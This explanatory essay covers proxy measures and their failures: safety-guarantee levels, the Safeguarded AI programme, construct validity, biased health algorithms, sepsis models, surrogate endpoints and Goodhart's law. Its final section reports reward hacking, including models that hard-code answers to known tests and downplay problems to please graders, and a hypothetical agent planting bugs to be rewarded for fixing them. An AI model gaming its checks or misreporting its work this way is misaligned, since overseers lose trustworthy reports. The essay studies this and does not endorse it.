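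Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked. Each part has its own scale, so Level 4 on one is not equivalent to Level 4 on another. "Fuzzing" in the table means using a tool that keeps generating new inputs to make the system fail.

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions are implicit in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
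| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | Human judges' intuitions | Ad hoc tests |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, tested against human-made ones | Natural language, interpreted by a black-box AI | Standard tests |
| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written rules for limited properties | Test templates with random contents |
| 4 | Models proved consistent with the laws of physics | Logic, with neural networks standing for some human concepts | Fuzzing from outside |
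| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | Parts written by AI and audited by people | Fuzzing that also uses the system's internal states |
| 6 | | Hand-written rules for comprehensive properties | A search that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in every context | The same, starting where trouble is likeliest |
| 8 | | | The same, with a known bound on what remains uncovered |
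| 9 | | | A sound upper bound on the chance of failure, which may be zero |
| 10 | | | The same, with a proof short enough for people to check |

They consider a verifier at Level 8 or above necessary for a strong guarantee. The following-distance proof would probably be Level 9 for verification but only Level 3 for specification, because it specifies just one limited property, not hitting the car in front.

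### What engineers have built since

The clearest successes since 2024 are in software, where the relevant "world" is a computer that engineers can describe almost exactly. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, November 2026) describes how AI agents at Google DeepMind proved security properties of the code library behind the messaging app Signal, down to the machine instructions. A small program checked the agents' proof, which runs to about 6.5 million lines. People therefore don't have to trust the agents, but they do have to trust the checking program and about 26,000 lines that define the security properties and the processor's behaviour.

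The news article *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* lists what the proof does not cover: group chats, the phone apps, key generation and side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from physical traces such as timing or power use. In August 2026, Proofcraft (2026) finished a proof that seL4, a small operating-system kernel, stops applications on a common type of processor from learning information without authorisation. Its announcement links to a list of the proof's assumptions.

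The largest public effort to develop the wider proposal is *Safeguarded AI*, a £59 million programme funded by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Its founding director was David Dalrymple, the first author of the 2024 proposal. The original plan was to show advanced AI doing valuable work under mathematical guarantees in areas where safety matters. ARIA hoped this would build a consensus that developers should deploy powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies what the AI does.

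The programme has since stopped recruiting a team to develop specialised AI because, as Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025), general models would probably acquire the needed abilities soon anyway. The £18 million for that work went to software tools for writing models, specifications and proofs. ARIA then cancelled a planned second round of projects on physical systems. It had hoped to demonstrate a safer way to deploy AI than open access to a general-purpose chat model, but it had expected that developers might restrict the riskiest AI, and they did not. Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme, judges in its May 2026 thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has also become less likely.

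As of December 2026 the programme is funding the tools and eight cybersecurity projects worth £22 million, and it is due to end in late 2027. Some earlier work on physical systems continues. One team interviewed more than 80 people in the pharmaceutical supply chain and built mathematical models of how it operates.

ARIA said it made the change because of the speed of AI progress and the political outlook, so the change is not evidence that guarantees for physical systems are impossible. As a result of the change, the programme's main demonstrations will be in the area where world models are easiest to write. Ammann expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will rest mainly on "the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people will have to audit carefully.

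### Objections to guarantees about an open world

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* gives the example of an AI system that diagnoses diseases and recommends treatments. Its world model would have to include a model of the human body. Building that would take measurements as well as physics, since whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells. A society would be even harder to model, because people change their behaviour in response to the system. So it may be impossible to build a world model accurate enough to make the guarantee meaningful.

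Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model should include its own uncertainty. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a system that is provably safe according to the model is safe in reality for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With one step per second and an ε of one in a million, the probability of a safe hour is at least 99.64%, which allows one failure in about 280 hours. To reach the Mobileye target of one in a billion per hour, ε would have to be below about 3 in 10 trillion.

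For human behaviour, they suggest a model that lists everything a person might do instead of predicting what the person will do. The verifier must then show that the system is safe in every case. RSS treats the driver in front this way, assuming that the driver may brake at any rate up to B. As in RSS, a longer list of possible actions leaves the system less freedom to do anything useful.

They also argue that an AI system able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity would show that accurate world models are possible. This inference seems too quick, because a plan needs only one route that works, while a safety proof has to cover every route that could end in harm. They further argue that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. That is a good answer to someone who would rely on testing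 alone, but it doesn't show that a model of medicine or politics can be good enough to support a strong guarantee.

Even with a perfect world model, harm would still be hard to define. Dalrymple and colleagues ask how anyone would formalise the rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice. People disagree about what counts as harm, and whether advice turns out badly depends on many facts about the recipient. A rule against advice that the chatbot "believes" to be harmful would require a way to read beliefs out of a neural network. A simpler proxy for harm would be subject to Goodhart's law.

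One approach is to start with narrower properties. A designer can define safety for a whole car as avoiding collisions, even though nobody can formally define what it means to recognise a pedestrian correctly. Another proposal is to build machines for making DNA that provably cannot produce certain pathogens. That guarantee would be valuable, but it would cover only the pathogens on the list, so a machine could still produce an unlisted dangerous sequence even if the proof were correct.

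Even with a good definition, a gap remains between the model and the machine. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have broken formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the hardware, and propose extending proofs to cover tamper-evident chips and sensors. For self-driving cars, they want monitors that check whether the assumptions still hold, and a backup controller that relies on weaker assumptions and guarantees less.

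Those measures help when someone has thought of the assumption. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe a harder case when they criticise simulators. Engineers might validate a simulator with one driving policy and then use it to test another. If the new policy makes an odd manoeuvre that confuses human drivers, the simulator may not represent their reaction, even if it predicted the old policy's results well. The same problem could affect any world model checked only against past behaviour.

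### Contracts satisfied for the wrong reason

A contract has the form "if assumption A holds, then guarantee G holds", which is logically true whenever A is false. A contract is *vacuous* if its assumption can never be true. This can happen by accident when different teams contribute assumptions. Suppose the planning team assumes that a car detects braking ahead within 0.2 seconds, while the sensor team assumes that detection takes three camera frames of 0.1 seconds each. No car can meet both assumptions, so a theorem prover could derive from them both that the car never crashes and that it always does.

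One simple check is to try to prove something absurd from the guarantee's assumptions. Another is to ask for one complete example, such as a recorded drive, in which every assumption holds.

An assumption can pass both checks and still be too strong to be useful. If a designer assumes that cars in front never brake harder than 5 m/s², the safe gap in the earlier example shrinks to 25.4 m. The proof is still valid, but it excludes the emergency stops that drivers keep a gap for. For this reason, it helps to measure how often A holds in practice. Suppose the chance of a fatal crash is at most one in a billion per hour while A holds, and A fails in one hour out of every thousand. Without knowing more about those hours, a designer can only promise that the overall chance of a fatal crash is at most about one in a thousand per hour.

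A system can also make its own assumption false. Suppose a hospital's contract for its alarm guarantees that a nurse answers each page within 30 minutes, provided there are no more than six pages an hour. The developers try two versions for 100 hours each and count breaches of the contract. Version 1 sends five pages an hour, and nurses answer 20 of its 500 pages late, which makes 20 breaches. Version 2 sends seven pages an hour and overwhelms the nurses, who answer 210 of its 700 pages late. None of these counts as a breach, because Version 2 always sends more than six pages an hour. Anyone who chose the version with fewer breaches, or trained a model to minimise them, would end up with Version 2.

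The software in this example need not intend to cheat. A self-driving car could do something similar by cutting in so sharply that another driver brakes harder than the model allows. The effect can also be gradual. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that people may drive more aggressively around self-driving cars once they are used to the cars, which would undermine safety evidence from the early years.

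One repair is to require G to hold at least until A first fails. This stops a system from passing by breaking its guarantee first and the assumption afterwards, but Version 2 would still pass, because it breaks the assumption before any nurse is late. A better repair is to remove from A everything the system controls. The alarm controls how many pages it sends, so the limit of six an hour belongs in its specification, and Version 2 then fails in all 100 hours.

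## Choosing a proxy and testing whether it tracks the target

A hospital can enforce a limit of six pages an hour because a log records every page, but no log records which patients were deteriorating. For that part of the requirement, the hospital needs a proxy and a reason to trust it. Choosing a proxy carefully means naming the construct, listing the proxies that could stand for it, writing down the measurement model that links each proxy to the construct, and then testing each proxy.

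Take the earlier case of American health systems choosing patients for extra support. The construct is how much care a patient will need next year. Candidate proxies include the cost of the patient's care, the number of chronic illnesses and the number of emergency visits. A simple measurement model for cost might be

cost = need × access + error

where access is the share of the needed care that the patient actually gets. Anyone who uses cost as a proxy for need is assuming that access is the same for everyone. If two patients both need $10,000 of care, but one gets all of it and the other gets 60%, their costs will be $10,000 and $6,000.

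The error term also matters, because averaging removes only some kinds of error. Jacobs and Wallach use height as an example. If someone measures a person many times with an unbiased ruler, the errors cancel out and the average approaches the true height. On dating websites, men exaggerate their height more often than women and by more, so averaging more profiles would not remove the error, and a comparison of men with women would also be wrong.

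Small assumptions about timing can also make a proxy inaccurate. Britain's Universal Credit system measured a claimant's monthly income by adding up the wages paid in a one-month window. Someone who received £1,000 on 30 March and £1,000 on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month, and so would lose benefits.

### Reliability and seven kinds of validity

Jacobs and Wallach's tests cover reliability (whether a measurement is repeatable) and seven aspects of construct validity. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) uses the same list to examine language models that judge the output of other models. The example in the table is an invented judge that scores a chatbot's answers for helpfulness from 1 to 10.

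| Property | What it requires | How the judge could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Test-retest reliability | Repeated measurements agree if the construct hasn't changed | The same answer gets 4 on Monday and 9 on Tuesday |
| Face validity | The measurements look plausible | A blank answer gets 10 |
| Content validity | The measure covers every relevant part of the construct and nothing else | The score reflects tone and ignores accuracy |
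| Convergent validity | The measure agrees with validated measures of the same construct | Expert reviewers rank the answers quite differently |
| Discriminant validity | The measure doesn't track other constructs more than it should | Padding an answer raises its score |
| Predictive validity | The measure predicts related things that nobody used to build it | Users who get high-scoring answers ask for help again just as often |
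| Hypothesis validity | The measure supports what people already know about the construct | Answers written with the product manual score no better than guesses |
| Consequential validity | The effects of using the measure are acceptable | A company picks the top-scoring chatbot, which is useless to people who need short answers |

A measure that lacks face validity can be ruled out, but having face validity does not show that a measure is valid, as *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (2022) points out. The same is true of reliability. In New York, a model that inferred teachers' effectiveness from their students' test scores gave one experienced teacher 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. His teaching is very unlikely to have changed that much, so something was wrong with the measure. But a consistent score could also be wrong.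 EVAAS, a widely used model of the same kind, consistently gave lower scores to teachers at schools with more poor students.

Convergent validity depends on the comparison measure. COMPAS, an American tool that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending, counts a new arrest within two years as reoffending. It would probably agree with other tools that count arrests, but they would all miss crimes that led to no arrest and count false arrests as reoffending.

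Developers can easily mistake test accuracy for predictive validity. Accurate predictions of next year's cost show only that a model trained on cost can predict cost. To test predictive validity, developers would compare the model's scores with something outside the model, such as the patients' health.

### When cost stood for need

Ziad Obermeyer and three colleagues ran that comparison in a study published in *Science* in 2019. They had the scores from a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for a programme of extra support, the data behind those scores, and the patients' health records. The sample was about 100,000, according to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare. The programme automatically selected patients at or above the 97th percentile of risk and referred others above the 55th to their doctors for a decision.

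The algorithm predicted cost, which looked like a good proxy by some measures of accuracy. The researchers then compared the health of Black and white patients with the same score. Among patients the algorithm rated very high-risk, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than white patients, according to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*. Unequal access to care explained the gap.

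To estimate the effect on selection, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and white patients at the cut-off were equally healthy (NIHCM's *Research Insights* describes the procedure). The share of Black patients among those selected for help rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They also retrained the algorithm to predict a combination of health and cost, which reduced the bias by 84%, as HealthExec reported. They began an unpaid collaboration to improve it further and offered other organisations free help.

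The study's measure of health was partly a proxy, because a chronic illness enters the records only after a doctor diagnoses it. Poor access to care would tend to leave Black patients' illnesses undiagnosed, so the study probably understated the gap.

### Why the data cannot supply the measurement model

Obermeyer and his colleagues could test cost as a proxy because they had separate evidence about health. Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023) explain in *Ground(less) Truth* why an algorithm cannot learn the link between proxy and target if the target never appears in the data.

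The work divides into measurement and prediction. Y\* is the target, Y the recorded proxy, X the information available to the algorithm, and D a past decision. A measurement model uses Y, and sometimes X and D, to estimate Y\*. A prediction model then learns to predict that estimate from X. Developers can test the prediction model on records held back from training, but they cannot test the measurement model this way because no record contains Y\*.

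In the earlier example of 40 transfers to intensive care, 20 deteriorating patients stayed on the ward. A second hospital could have only 40 deteriorating patients, with doctors transferring exactly those 40. An alarm that predicts transfers perfectly would miss 20 deteriorating patients in the first hospital and none in the second. If the two hospitals' records are identical, any algorithm will learn the same thing from both, so distinguishing them requires information from outside the records.

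Guerdan and colleagues use a causal diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects, to separate five ways that a proxy can mislead:

- *Outcome measurement error.* The proxy differs systematically from the target, as transfers differ from deterioration.
- *Intervention effects.* The decision changes the outcome. A nurse treats a patient early, and the record shows no transfer.
- *Selective labels.* The records show what happened only under the decision that someone took. A court can find out whether a defendant would be rearrested on bail only if a judge grants bail.
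- *Selection bias.* Past decisions depended on who the person was. If judges rarely released people from one district, the data contain few outcomes for that district.
- *Confounding.* Something missing from the records affected both the decision and the outcome. A nurse calls a doctor because a patient looks grey, and patients who look grey are also more likely to die. The records may then make calling a doctor look dangerous.

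Measurement error can affect any task. The other four arise only when the decision can change the outcome (an arrow from D to Y and Y\* in the diagram). Many laboratory experiments on how people work with AI lack that arrow. For example, when volunteers use an algorithm to estimate the nutritional content of a meal, their answers don't change the meal. Success in such an experiment is therefore weak evidence of success in a hospital, where decisions do change outcomes.

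Guerdan and colleagues list five earlier methods for combining human and machine judgment that assume Y = Y\*. They recommend several ways to test this assumption. Developers can train a model on one proxy and check its predictions against other proxies. They can also generate artificial data in which the target is known, although whoever generates the data also chooses how the proxy relates to the target. A third option is the Oracle Test, a thought experiment in which developers imagine a model that predicts the proxy perfectly and ask what would still worry them. For the ward alarm, they would still worry about the 20 deteriorating patients whom nobody transferred.

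### A sepsis score in another hospital

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes electronic health record software, released a model to predict sepsis, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Epic reported that the model scored between 0.76 and 0.83 at ranking patients by risk, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

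In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an independent test of the model on more than 38,000 hospitalisations there, and the score was only 0.63. Patient Safety Solutions gives the model's sensitivity as 33% and its specificity as 83%, which means the model caught a third of the sepsis cases and raised no alert for 83% of the other hospitalisations. About 6.6% of the hospitalisations involved sepsis, so at these rates 1,000 hospitalisations would produce 22 correct alerts, 159 false alerts and 44 missed cases.

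Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong and attributed the disagreement to the definition of sepsis. Epic had defined it by billing codes, a definition he called "imprecise and not the one that is clinically meaningful". Hospitals had read Epic's figure as a measure of how well the model predicted sepsis in patients, when it measured how well the model predicted a billing record.

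The model also used antibiotics as an input. Doctors often prescribe antibiotics because they suspect an infection, so the score partly reflected what staff already suspected. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that independent tests of the model at other hospitals gave ranking scores from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83.

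Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can tune on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026). Its ranking scores were 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version on the same visits. This time Epic's own figures, 0.83 to 0.86, were reasonably accurate. As of August 2025, 731 hospitals used the new version, and more than 100 health care organisations still used the old one.

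A good ranking score does not show how useful the alarm will be. To catch 60% of cases, one health system had to set the alert level at 14 out of 100 and another at 37, so a hospital that copied another's setting could get very different results. The score also depends on how researchers count predictions. At Michigan it was 0.82 when the researchers counted each visit once. When they checked every prediction against the next four hours, it fell to 0.75, and staff would have had to evaluate 69 alerts to find one case.

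The new study also relied on a proxy, the clinical definition Sepsis-3, which the researchers applied automatically to the records. Their version required a culture (a laboratory test for infection) and at least two doses of antibiotics. A patient whose sepsis nobody noticed or treated would not count as a case, so missing that patient would not lower the model's measured performance. An alert might also prompt a doctor to order the culture and antibiotics that turn a patient into a recorded case. Wong and colleagues found no significant change in sepsis rates after the new version went live, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely. But *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* notes that the new version was trained on Sepsis-3, so it may have performed well partly because the researchers tested it with the same definition it had learned.

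### Why correlation is not enough

Medical researchers learned from surrogate endpoints that a proxy can track its target closely in every hospital and still be a poor guide to action. A surrogate endpoint is a measurement, such as blood pressure, that a trial uses in place of the outcome patients care about, such as survival. Surrogates let researchers get an answer sooner and with fewer patients.

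In the 1980s, doctors knew that heart attack survivors with frequent irregular heartbeats were more likely to die. Drugs such as encainide and flecainide suppressed those heartbeats, and many doctors prescribed them in the hope of preventing deaths. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether the drugs did prevent deaths. Patients first tried the drugs. For the main comparison, researchers took only the patients whose irregular heartbeats had been suppressed and randomly assigned them to continue with a drug or take a placebo.

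The organisers stopped the encainide and flecainide part of the trial early, in 1989. The full report in 1991 covered 1,498 patients, followed for ten months on average. Of the 755 patients on the drugs, 63 (8.3%) had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). The drugs had suppressed the surrogate, irregular heartbeats, in every one of these patients, so better suppression would not have prevented the extra deaths. Irregular heartbeats were a sign of a damaged heart, and the drugs removed the sign while making fatal heart rhythms more likely.

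Also in 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice published a stricter test for a surrogate. A surrogate must predict the true outcome, and it must also capture the treatment's whole effect on that outcome. In symbols, the second condition is

P(outcome | surrogate, treatment) = P(outcome | surrogate)

A surrogate should correlate with the outcome, and once someone knows a patient's surrogate value, learning which treatment the patient received should not change the predicted outcome. Correlation does not establish the second condition. CAST's surrogate failed it because the drugs could cause death through a mechanism other than the irregular heartbeats they suppressed.

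A proxy's correlation with its target can mislead, as an invented example shows. A company wants students to learn from its tutoring app, and it uses the number of exercises they complete each week as a proxy for their exam marks. It then adds a button that shows the next step of a solution. Every student completes five more exercises a week, but learns less from them and scores four marks lower. Students who complete more exercises still tend to score higher, and the correlation is exactly as strong as before, because the change shifted every student's figures by the same amounts.

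| School | Exercises before | Marks before | Exercises after | Marks after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 10, 15 | 50, 60, 70 | 10, 15, 20 | 46, 56, 66 |
| B | 5, 10, 15 | 60, 70, 80 | 10, 15, 20 | 56, 66, 76 |

Within each school, the number of exercises students do correlates perfectly with their marks, before and after the button is launched, because keener students do more exercises and also get better marks. The button doesn't make anyone keener, but an analyst who saw that each extra exercise goes with two more marks would expect it to add ten marks. A new validation study after the launch would find the same reassuring correlation.

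Checking Prentice's condition would reveal the problem. In school A, a student who completes ten exercises gets 60 marks without the button and 46 with it. The button lowers the student's mark by four, not 14, because the student who completes ten exercises with it completed only five without it. But the company can make this comparison only if it has exam marks from students with the button. Validating a surrogate requires data on the true outcome, and a surrogate that works for one drug or app feature may fail for the next. Training an AI system to raise a proxy is also an intervention, so a correlation measured before training is similarly weak evidence that the proxy will track the target afterwards.

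### Checking a sample of the target

The most direct remedy is to measure the true target in a small random sample and use the results to correct the proxy. Dell and Rambachan (2026), in *The Measurement Revolution?*, explain how to do this when an AI model has labelled a large dataset. For an average, the corrected estimate is

average AI label, all cases + average of (expert label − AI label), audited cases

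Suppose a language model reads 10,000 patient charts and marks 7.2% as showing deterioration. Specialists review 400 of these charts, chosen at random, and find deterioration in 22 (5.5%), while the model had marked 30 (7.5%). The model's rate is two percentage points too high in the sample, so subtracting two points from 7.2% gives a corrected estimate of 5.2% for all 10,000 charts.

The correction works no matter how biased the model is, provided that the specialists label the sample well. A better model makes the estimate more precise. If the model and the specialists disagree on only ten of the 400 charts, the margin of error is about 1.6 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for the specialists' 400 labels alone. To reach 1.6 points without the model, the specialists would have to read about 800 charts. If the model were much less accurate, its 10,000 labels would add almost no precision.

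Dell and Rambachan say a couple of hundred careful labels are often enough for a yes-or-no question and a reasonably accurate model. Rare cases may need more. Auditors can deliberately sample more of the charts that look suspicious, as long as every chart has a known, nonzero chance of being selected and they weight the results accordingly. If they review only charts that contain the word "deteriorating", they learn nothing about the model's errors on the rest.

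### Certifying a proxy against a sealed sample

An audit loses its value if people use it to search for a proxy that passes, because among enough candidates, one will probably do well by luck. *ProxyGuard* (Mahato and Dhungana, 2026) addresses this problem for proxy datasets, such as artificial patient records that a hospital shares in place of real ones. The same statistical problem arises when the proxy is a metric.

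The researchers first finish building every candidate, list the losses that matter and set a limit for each loss. They then test each candidate on a random sample from the target population that has been kept sealed until this point. A candidate passes only if the data, after a correction for the number of candidates, support the claim that every loss is below its limit.

Suppose the limit is an error rate of 8%, and a model trained on the proxy data makes 50 errors on 1,000 target records. One of Mahato and Dhungana's formulas, applied at the 5% level, gives an upper bound of about 7.7% on the model's true error rate, so the model would pass if it were the only candidate. If it were the best of 20 candidates, correcting for the number of candidates would raise the bound to about 9.1%, and the model would not pass.

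In 5,000 simulated searches through 20 candidates, choosing by the raw results approved at least one bad candidate every time. Testing each candidate separately at the usual significance level did so in 44% of searches, and the corrected test did so in 1.9%. A candidate that doesn't pass may still be good, so Mahato and Dhungana call it "unresolved" unless separate evidence shows that it breaks a limit.

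Two methods test whether a dataset generator is reliable, since one good dataset may be a lucky draw. The first tests each dataset and counts those that pass. The second scores many independent datasets on the same target sample, estimates a lower bound on the share that do well, and subtracts an allowance for bad ones that pass by chance. In a simulation with a required reliability of 80% and a true reliability of 95%, the second method certified the generator 64.2% of the time and the first only 5.6%. The first did better when the evidence about each dataset was strong, and in the tests on real data the second never certified a generator that the first did not.

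A certificate covers only the listed losses and the population that supplied the sample, so it does not cover small groups that nobody listed. The target labels in the sample must also be right. If the sealed sample recorded transfers to intensive care, the procedure would certify a proxy for transfers, even if the intended target was something else.

### When nobody can audit the target

Sometimes the only audited data come from a different setting. Evaluators must then assume that some of what they learned there also holds in the new setting, and their answer can depend heavily on which part they assume holds. Suppose specialists at one hospital review 1,000 charts and find 100 deteriorating patients. The AI model marked 80 of those patients and 45 of the other 900. At a second hospital, which has no specialists available to review charts, the model marks 200 of 1,000 charts.

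Dell and Rambachan describe two possible assumptions. Under *outcome stability*, marked charts are as likely to belong to deteriorating patients at the second hospital as at the first, and so are unmarked charts. At the first hospital, 64% of marked charts and 2.3% of unmarked ones belonged to deteriorating patients, which implies about 146 deteriorating patients at the second. Under *measurement stability*, the model makes errors at the same rates in both hospitals, marking the charts of 80% of deteriorating patients and 5% of others, which implies 200 deteriorating patients at the second.

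If the second hospital differs only in having sicker patients, who show the same signs of illness, measurement stability is more plausible than outcome stability, because a mark is more likely to be correct where more patients are deteriorating. If its staff write charts differently, measurement stability may fail. Surrogate outcomes also rely on outcome stability, and CAST shows how an intervention can make it fail.

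Another option is to combine several proxies that fail for different reasons. With at least three proxies for a yes-or-no construct, statisticians can estimate each one's error rates from the pattern of agreement among them, without observing the target. This works only if every proxy is better than chance and their errors are independent given the true answer.

Three language models are unlikely to meet the second condition, because they learn from much of the same data and tend to make the same mistakes. If each is wrong on 10% of charts, a majority vote is wrong on 2.8% when their errors are independent, but still on 10% when they are all wrong on the same charts. The hospital would do better to combine a laboratory result, a nurse's rating and a record of later deaths.

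A sensitivity analysis shows how wrong the measurement model would have to be to change the decision. Suppose Alarm A catches 80% of the patients recorded as deteriorating and Alarm B catches 75%, but 40% of deteriorating patients are never recorded as such. A catches more patients overall unless B's catch rate among the unrecorded patients is over 7.5 percentage points higher than A's. If B was designed for patients whom doctors tend to overlook, a difference that large is quite possible, and the hospital should not choose A on the recorded figures alone.

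If a small and plausible error would reverse the decision and no audit is possible, the hospital can decline to use the proxy. It might keep the software but describe its output as "predicted transfer to intensive care", which it can test. Jacobs and Wallach go further, arguing that people should not use a measure at all if its consequences would compromise values they want to uphold. They think no system can fully capture crime from arrest data, so more modelling would not be enough for a tool like COMPAS.

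If the hospital declines to use an alarm, nurses still have to decide which patient to see first, and their judgment involves an unwritten measurement model. A proxy with known faults may be better than the nurses' unaided judgment. To find out, the hospital can have specialists review a random sample of charts, then compare both the proxy and the nurses' judgment with the specialists' findings.

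## What training on a proxy does to the proxy

Specialists who review a sample of charts learn how well a proxy works on a hospital's current cases. Once developers train a system to raise that proxy, the system may start to produce cases that were rare or absent in the sample. The tutoring app's hint button was a single change that had this effect. Training an AI model makes thousands of small changes and keeps the ones that raise the score.

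Much of the evidence comes from *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that led to higher rewards. Its rule for choosing actions is its *policy*. Chatbot developers often use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a second model called a *reward model* learns to predict which answer they would choose, and the chatbot trains on the reward model's scores. The target is a good answer and the proxy is the score. *Reward hacking* means getting a high proxy reward while doing badly on the target.

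### Four ways the link can break

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law. The simplest is *regressional* and affects any inexact measure. For example, if a developer has a chatbot write 100 answers to a question and keeps the one with the highest reward-model score, that answer is probably good, but the reward model probably also overrated it.

In *extremal* Goodhart, optimisation pushes the system into a region where the proxy no longer tracks the goal as it did before. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the example of answer length. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may learn that longer is better without limit. A chatbot trained on its scores then writes answers longer than any in that data, at lengths where adding more no longer helps. Gao and his co-authors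 had seen trained models write very long answers when people would have preferred short ones. *Embedded Agency* (2019) notes that this failure is harder to anticipate than the regressional kind, because behaviour can change sharply as optimisation increases.

*Causal* Goodhart occurs when a designer acts on a proxy that is correlated with the goal but does not cause it. For example, good answers might tend to include references because writers who check their facts also note where they found them. A developer who rewards references will get more references, but not more checking. The proxy can fail from the first added reference, even if the answer still looks ordinary.

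In *adversarial* Goodhart, an agent with different goals exploits the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant mention the story of British officials in India who paid for dead cobras, which led people to breed cobras for the reward. A coding agent rewarded for every bug it fixes could plant bugs first. People can also exploit measures used for AI systems, for example by tuning a system to a published fairness metric or a regulator's threshold.

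Gao and colleagues thought their 2022 models were too weak to use adversarial strategies. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* reports that more recent models routinely write code that returns the expected answers to known tests, and that they downplay problems to score well. It can be hard to tell whether such behaviour is a habit left over from training or a strategy for pleasing the grader. The difference matters because a strategy can adapt when the grading changes.

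### How much of a high score is error

The regressional effect has an exact formula in a simple case. Let the target T be normally distributed with mean zero, and let the proxy be P = T + E, where E is an independent normal error, also with mean zero. Write w for the target's share of the proxy's variance:

w = σ²(target) / (σ²(target) + σ²(error))

The covariance of T and P is σ²(target), because the error is independent of the target. The covariance of T − wP and P is therefore σ²(target) − w(σ²(target) + σ²(error)), which is zero. For jointly normal variables, zero covariance implies independence, so T − wP averages zero whatever the score is. The expected target at a score of u is then

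E[T | P = u] = u · σ²(target) / (σ²(target) + σ²(error))

If the target has a variance of 1 and the error has a variance of 0.25, w is 0.8. An answer that scores 3 then has an expected target value of 2.4 and an expected error of 0.6.

A developer who knows the variances can correct for this, but the correction changes the choice only when some scores are more reliable than others. For example, an answer that scores 2.6 with an error variance of 0.04 has an expected value of 2.5, so it is a better choice than the answer that scored 3.

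In this model, the target never falls as the proxy score rises, because each extra point on the proxy adds 0.8 points to the target. Gao and colleagues point out that if the target falls, another mechanism or another kind of error must be the cause.

A proxy's error may be *heavy-tailed*, meaning that huge errors are rare but far more common than under a normal distribution. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) shows that normally distributed error produces only a weak Goodhart effect. If the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the target's, then among the highest proxy scores, a higher score goes with a lower target value.

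A simple way to model a heavy tail is to add a glitch that gives 10 extra points to one answer in 1,000, whatever its quality. An answer that scores 3 still has an expected value of 2.4, but an answer that scores 10 almost certainly contains the glitch, so its expected value is zero. The next table shows what happens when a developer generates several answers to each question and keeps the highest-scoring one.

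| Answers generated | Chance of at least one glitch | Expected target value, normal error only | Expected target value, with glitch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 10% | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | 3.4 | 1.3 |

A validation study of a few hundred answers might include no glitches, and it would find a correlation of about 0.9 between proxy and target.

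### When a proxy is safe to optimise

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy reward *unhackable* if no change of policy raises the expected proxy reward while lowering the expected true reward. In its example, a robot cleans a house for an owner who values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen at one point each. If the robot earns a point each for the attic and the bedroom, the proxy is unhackable, even though it ignores the kitchen. If the robot earns a point only for the attic, the proxy is hackable, because cleaning just the attic scores more than cleaning just the bedroom and kitchen, even though the owner would prefer the two clean rooms.

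The two-room proxy is safe only because the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. Suppose it can also decide at random whether to clean a room. A policy of cleaning the attic half the time and never cleaning the kitchen scores 0.5 on the proxy and is worth 0.5 to the owner. A policy of cleaning the attic 40% of the time and the kitchen every time scores only 0.4 on the proxy but is worth 1.4. Switching from the second policy to the first raises the proxy score by 0.1 and lowers the value to the owner by 0.9.

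Skalse and colleagues prove that when a system can follow any policy, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. Expected reward is a sum of how often the policy takes each action in each situation, weighted by the reward for that action. Outside those two cases, some change in behaviour will raise expected reward under one measure and lower it under the other.

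This is a very strict test, as they acknowledge, because a proxy fails if a harmful change exists, whether or not training would find it. Almost every useful proxy fails, so failure is little evidence of how dangerous a particular proxy is. They also cite an experiment in which Pan and colleagues built proxies by hand and optimised them. Reward hacking occurred in five of nine settings.

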